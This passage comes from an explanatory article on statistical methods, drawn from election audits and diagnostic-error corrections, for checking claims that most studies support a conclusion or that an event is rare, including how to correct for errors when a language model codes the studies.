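If the winner's reported share is 60% and the allowance is one point, each vote for the winner multiplies $T$ by 1.18 and each vote against multiplies it by 0.82. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, $T$ reaches 10.15 and the audit ends.

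If the true share is exactly 50%, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten. (The limit is 9.9 rather than 10 because some games end at 0.011 instead.) Auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot without raising the risk. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), no other test with the same risk limit needs fewer draws on average to decide between the same two shares, provided the sample size has no cap.

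The same method works for the climate abstracts. For the claim that most abstracts that take a position endorse human causation, an abstract with no position is like a blank ballot. If the verifier tests the reported share of 97.1% with no allowance and a 5% risk limit, she can stop when $T$ reaches 20, which happens if the first five abstracts that take a position all endorse human causation. Only about a third of the abstracts take a position, so she would expect to draw about 15 to find five that do. Her sample would confirm that a majority of those abstracts endorse human causation, but not that 97% do.

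### How many draws it takes

Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, cites an approximation for the expected number of draws, which comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, the best-known version of this test:

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk limit and $m$ is the gap between the two shares, so a split of 60% to 40% has a gap of 0.2. The formula holds because, when the reported share is right, the logarithm of the score $T$ rises by about $m^2/2$ per draw and has to rise by $\ln(1/\alpha)$ in total.

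At a 5% risk limit, the formula gives about 14 draws for a true share of 83%, about 150 for 60% and about 15,000 for 51%. It is fairly accurate: for a 60% share and a 10% limit, it gives 115 draws, and simulations averaged 119.

The formula does not include the length of the list. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's win in California in 2008, where he reportedly received 61.1% of the vote, with about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots. These figures are averages, and a sample of average size is enough only a bit more than half the time. For roughly a 90% chance of finishing with a single sample, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) recommends two to four times the average, which for a 60% share means 300 to 600 studies.

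With short lists, the formula can give more draws than there are studies. For the invented midwife-care trials, where the share is 83% (ten of 12), it gives 14 draws. For the antidepressant trials, of which 53 out of 105 were positive, it gives about 66,000. In both cases, reading every trial takes less work and leaves no sampling error. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) notes that auditors may switch to a full count at any time, for instance when it would be quicker, and a verifier who has begun to sample can do the same.

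Part of the waste on short lists comes from returning each ballot after drawing it. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, counts this among BRAVO's limitations. Rivest's own test draws without replacement and stops when

$$a - b > \beta\sqrt{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the number of ballots for the reported winner so far, $b$ is the number against, and $\beta$ comes from a table. For 100 studies and a 5% risk limit, $\beta$ is 2.236, so a verifier who has read 25 studies can stop if at least 19 of them support the claim.

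Rivest's test also doesn't use the reported share, which helps when a writer has exaggerated. Suppose a report claims 70% support and the true figure is 60%. "Most" is true, but 60% is slightly closer to a tie than to 70% by the measure BRAVO uses, so BRAVO's score tends to drift downwards and the verifier will probably have to read every source. Rivest found that his test needed about 20% more draws than BRAVO when the reported share was correct, which seems reasonable if the verifier doesn't trust the writer's figure.

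### Checking the codes instead of recounting

If the claim comes with a record that gives a code for every study, the verifier can do much better. She first checks that the codes add up to the stated total, then draws studies at random and compares each one with its code. Lindeman and Stark call the equivalent for ballots a comparison audit. With a 10% risk limit and no errors in the sample, the auditors can stop after $4.8/m$ ballots, where $m$ is the gap in votes divided by the number of all ballots, including blank ones. A verifier would therefore count the unclear studies in the total.

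The saving is largest for narrow majorities, because the number of draws grows with $1/m$ rather than $1/m^2$. The table applies when every study is coded yes or no.

| True share | Drawing studies and counting afresh, 10% risk | Comparing studies with their codes, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 10 |
| 60% | 115 | 24 |
| 55% | 460 | 48 |
| 51% | 11,500 | 240 |

A false majority requires many wrong codes. If 600 of 1,000 studies are coded yes and 400 no, at least 100 of the yes codes would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. That is 10% of the list, and a random sample of 24 studies would probably include at least one of the miscoded studies.

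An audit that turns up an error can continue, but it needs a larger sample. In this example, the required sample rises from 24 to 31 if a study coded yes turns out to be unclear, and to 59 if it should have been coded no.

Auditors in Merced County, California, used this method in 2011 to check a mayoral election with a margin of about 2.7%. The county's machines couldn't report how they had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read images of all 7,120 ballots, and the auditors posted its readings online before the audit. They then drew 198 ballots and found that the software had read each one correctly. Counting a random sample without those readings would have taken roughly 6,000 draws.

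The verifier can also use one sample to check several claims if she codes each study for all of them. The risk limit still applies to each claim separately, so if a report made 30 false majority claims and she tested each at 5%, one or two might pass.

### "Rarely" and the rule of three

To check "rarely", a verifier can look for events in a random sample. If a sample of $n$ items contains none, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

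The rule follows from the chance that all $n$ items in a sample are clean. If the true rate is $q$, that chance is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. Supporting a claim of "under 1 in 1,000" therefore takes about 3,000 clean items, and supporting "the chatbot makes up a source in fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts" takes about 30,000. The same calculation gives the European Commission's figure of 1 in 1,200 for a reaction that none of 3,600 people had. If the sample contains one event, supporting "under 1 in 1,000" takes about 4,700 items instead of 3,000.

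A sample with no recorded events is good evidence of a low rate only if the search was likely to find them. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Automated checkers can also miss events. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked conversations with transaction agents reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. If a checker detects only one event in five, finding none in 3,000 items limits the rate to about 1 in 200, not 1 in 1,000.

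### Correcting for a coder's mistakes

A language model can code thousands of studies for little money, so a reviewer could have it code the whole list instead of a sample. A program can add up the codes, since models often get addition wrong, but some of the codes will be wrong too, and those errors may not cancel out.

A coder's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of supporting studies that it codes as supporting. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of the other studies that it codes as not supporting. If the true share is $\theta$, the expected share of "yes" codes is

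$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 45% of the studies found a benefit, and the model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It correctly codes 42.75% of the list as "yes" and wrongly adds another 11%, so a minority appears to be a majority of about 54%. Coding more studies would make that figure more precise but would not correct it. With these error rates, any true share above 40% looks like a majority.

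Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, deal with the same problem in models that grade other models' answers. They use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation for the true share:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the example, this is (0.5375 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 45%.

The verifier has to estimate the model's error rates by coding some studies by hand, which adds uncertainty. If she measured the same rates on 100 supporting and 100 non-supporting studies, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 38% to 51% however many studies the model had coded, so it would not quite rule out a majority.

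With less hand-coding, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a test of whether titles that models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on three titles, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

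Better coders can get a narrow majority wrong too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. A coder with those rates would turn a true share of 55% into an apparent 49%, so a correct "most" would look wrong.

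### Adding a hand-checked sample to the model's labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's labels for a large set with human labels for a small random sample from the same population. For a share, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

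where $f$ is the model's label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), $Y_i$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of studies that only the model has coded, and $n$ is the number that both have coded. In words, the verifier takes the model's share and subtracts the amount by which the model was too generous in the hand-checked sample.

Suppose the same model codes 10,000 studies, and the verifier codes a random sample of 400 herself. She finds that 180 support the claim, while the model coded 215 as supporting it. The model's share was therefore 8.75 percentage points too high in her sample. The model also coded 53.75% of the other 9,600 studies as supporting the claim, so she subtracts 8.75 points and estimates that 45% do.

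| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 54% | 1.0 points |
| The 400 hand-checked studies alone | 45% | 4.9 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 45% | 4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 45% | 3.6 points |

The uncorrected labels give the smallest margin of error, but their estimate is wrong. Without the model, the verifier would have to check about 730 studies by hand to match the 3.6-point margin.

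Angelopoulos and colleagues found savings of this kind on real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with a model and 449 without it. To show that the Amazon had lost any forest between 2000 and 2015, they needed 21 hand-labelled parcels of land with a model and 35 without it.

The saving depends on the quality of the model's labels. With poor labels, the original method can do worse than the hand-checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts for label quality by multiplying the model's labels by a factor $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if it is 1, the estimate is the same as the original method's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased.

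Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for checking a single list, because the verifier can draw her sample from that list. Rogan and Gladen's correction is useful when she has hand-coded studies from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that this correction can stay unbiased when the hand-coded set differs from the rest, while the alternatives may not. But it requires the model's error rates to be the same in both sets, and a model that codes drug trials well may do badly on studies of teaching. Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct.

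### What a random sample can't catch

A writer who offers ten studies as a sample may have picked ones that support her claim, which is easy to do if 400 of 1,000 studies support it. The verifier should draw the sample herself, in a way that others can check. In Merced, each of the four people present supplied two digits of a starting number, and a published program used that number to select the ballots. Nobody could have predicted the selection, and anyone with the starting number could repeat it. If an agent reports only that it picked 20 papers "at random", readers can't repeat the draw or confirm that it was unpredictable.

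Even an honest random sample tests the claim only under the writer's rule for what counts as support. For the midwife-care trials, "12 of 15 in favour" and "11 of 15 not significant" would both pass any audit of the codes. Sampling therefore can't reveal whether a writer chose the rule to get the answer she wanted. The verifier has to judge the rule itself, and try others if she doubts it.

Sources missing from the list are harder to deal with. Of the 77 antidepressant trials published in journals, 62 looked positive. A verifier sampling from those 77 would have needed about 16 draws to confirm a majority, but could not have drawn any of the 28 unpublished trials. Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit may be "mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has lost, added or altered ballots.

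Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, offer a partial remedy. Suppose a manifest lists 22,371 ballots, but the auditors know only that voters cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and count a vote against the reported winner whenever they can't find the corresponding ballot. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result below the stated limit. Similarly, a verifier can count a listed study against the stated proportion if she can't get the full text.

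According to the FDA's files, there were at most 105 antidepressant trials. If the 28 missing trials are counted as negative, 59% of the total are positive. Confirming a majority that size by sampling would take about 180 draws, more than there are files, so the verifier should read all 105.

The remedy requires an upper limit on the true total, and Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help without one. In elections, the list of registered voters provides that limit. Some medical questions have a trials register, but for most subjects nobody knows how many studies exist. In those cases, a verifier can confirm only that most of the listed studies support the claim, so the claim should name the list.
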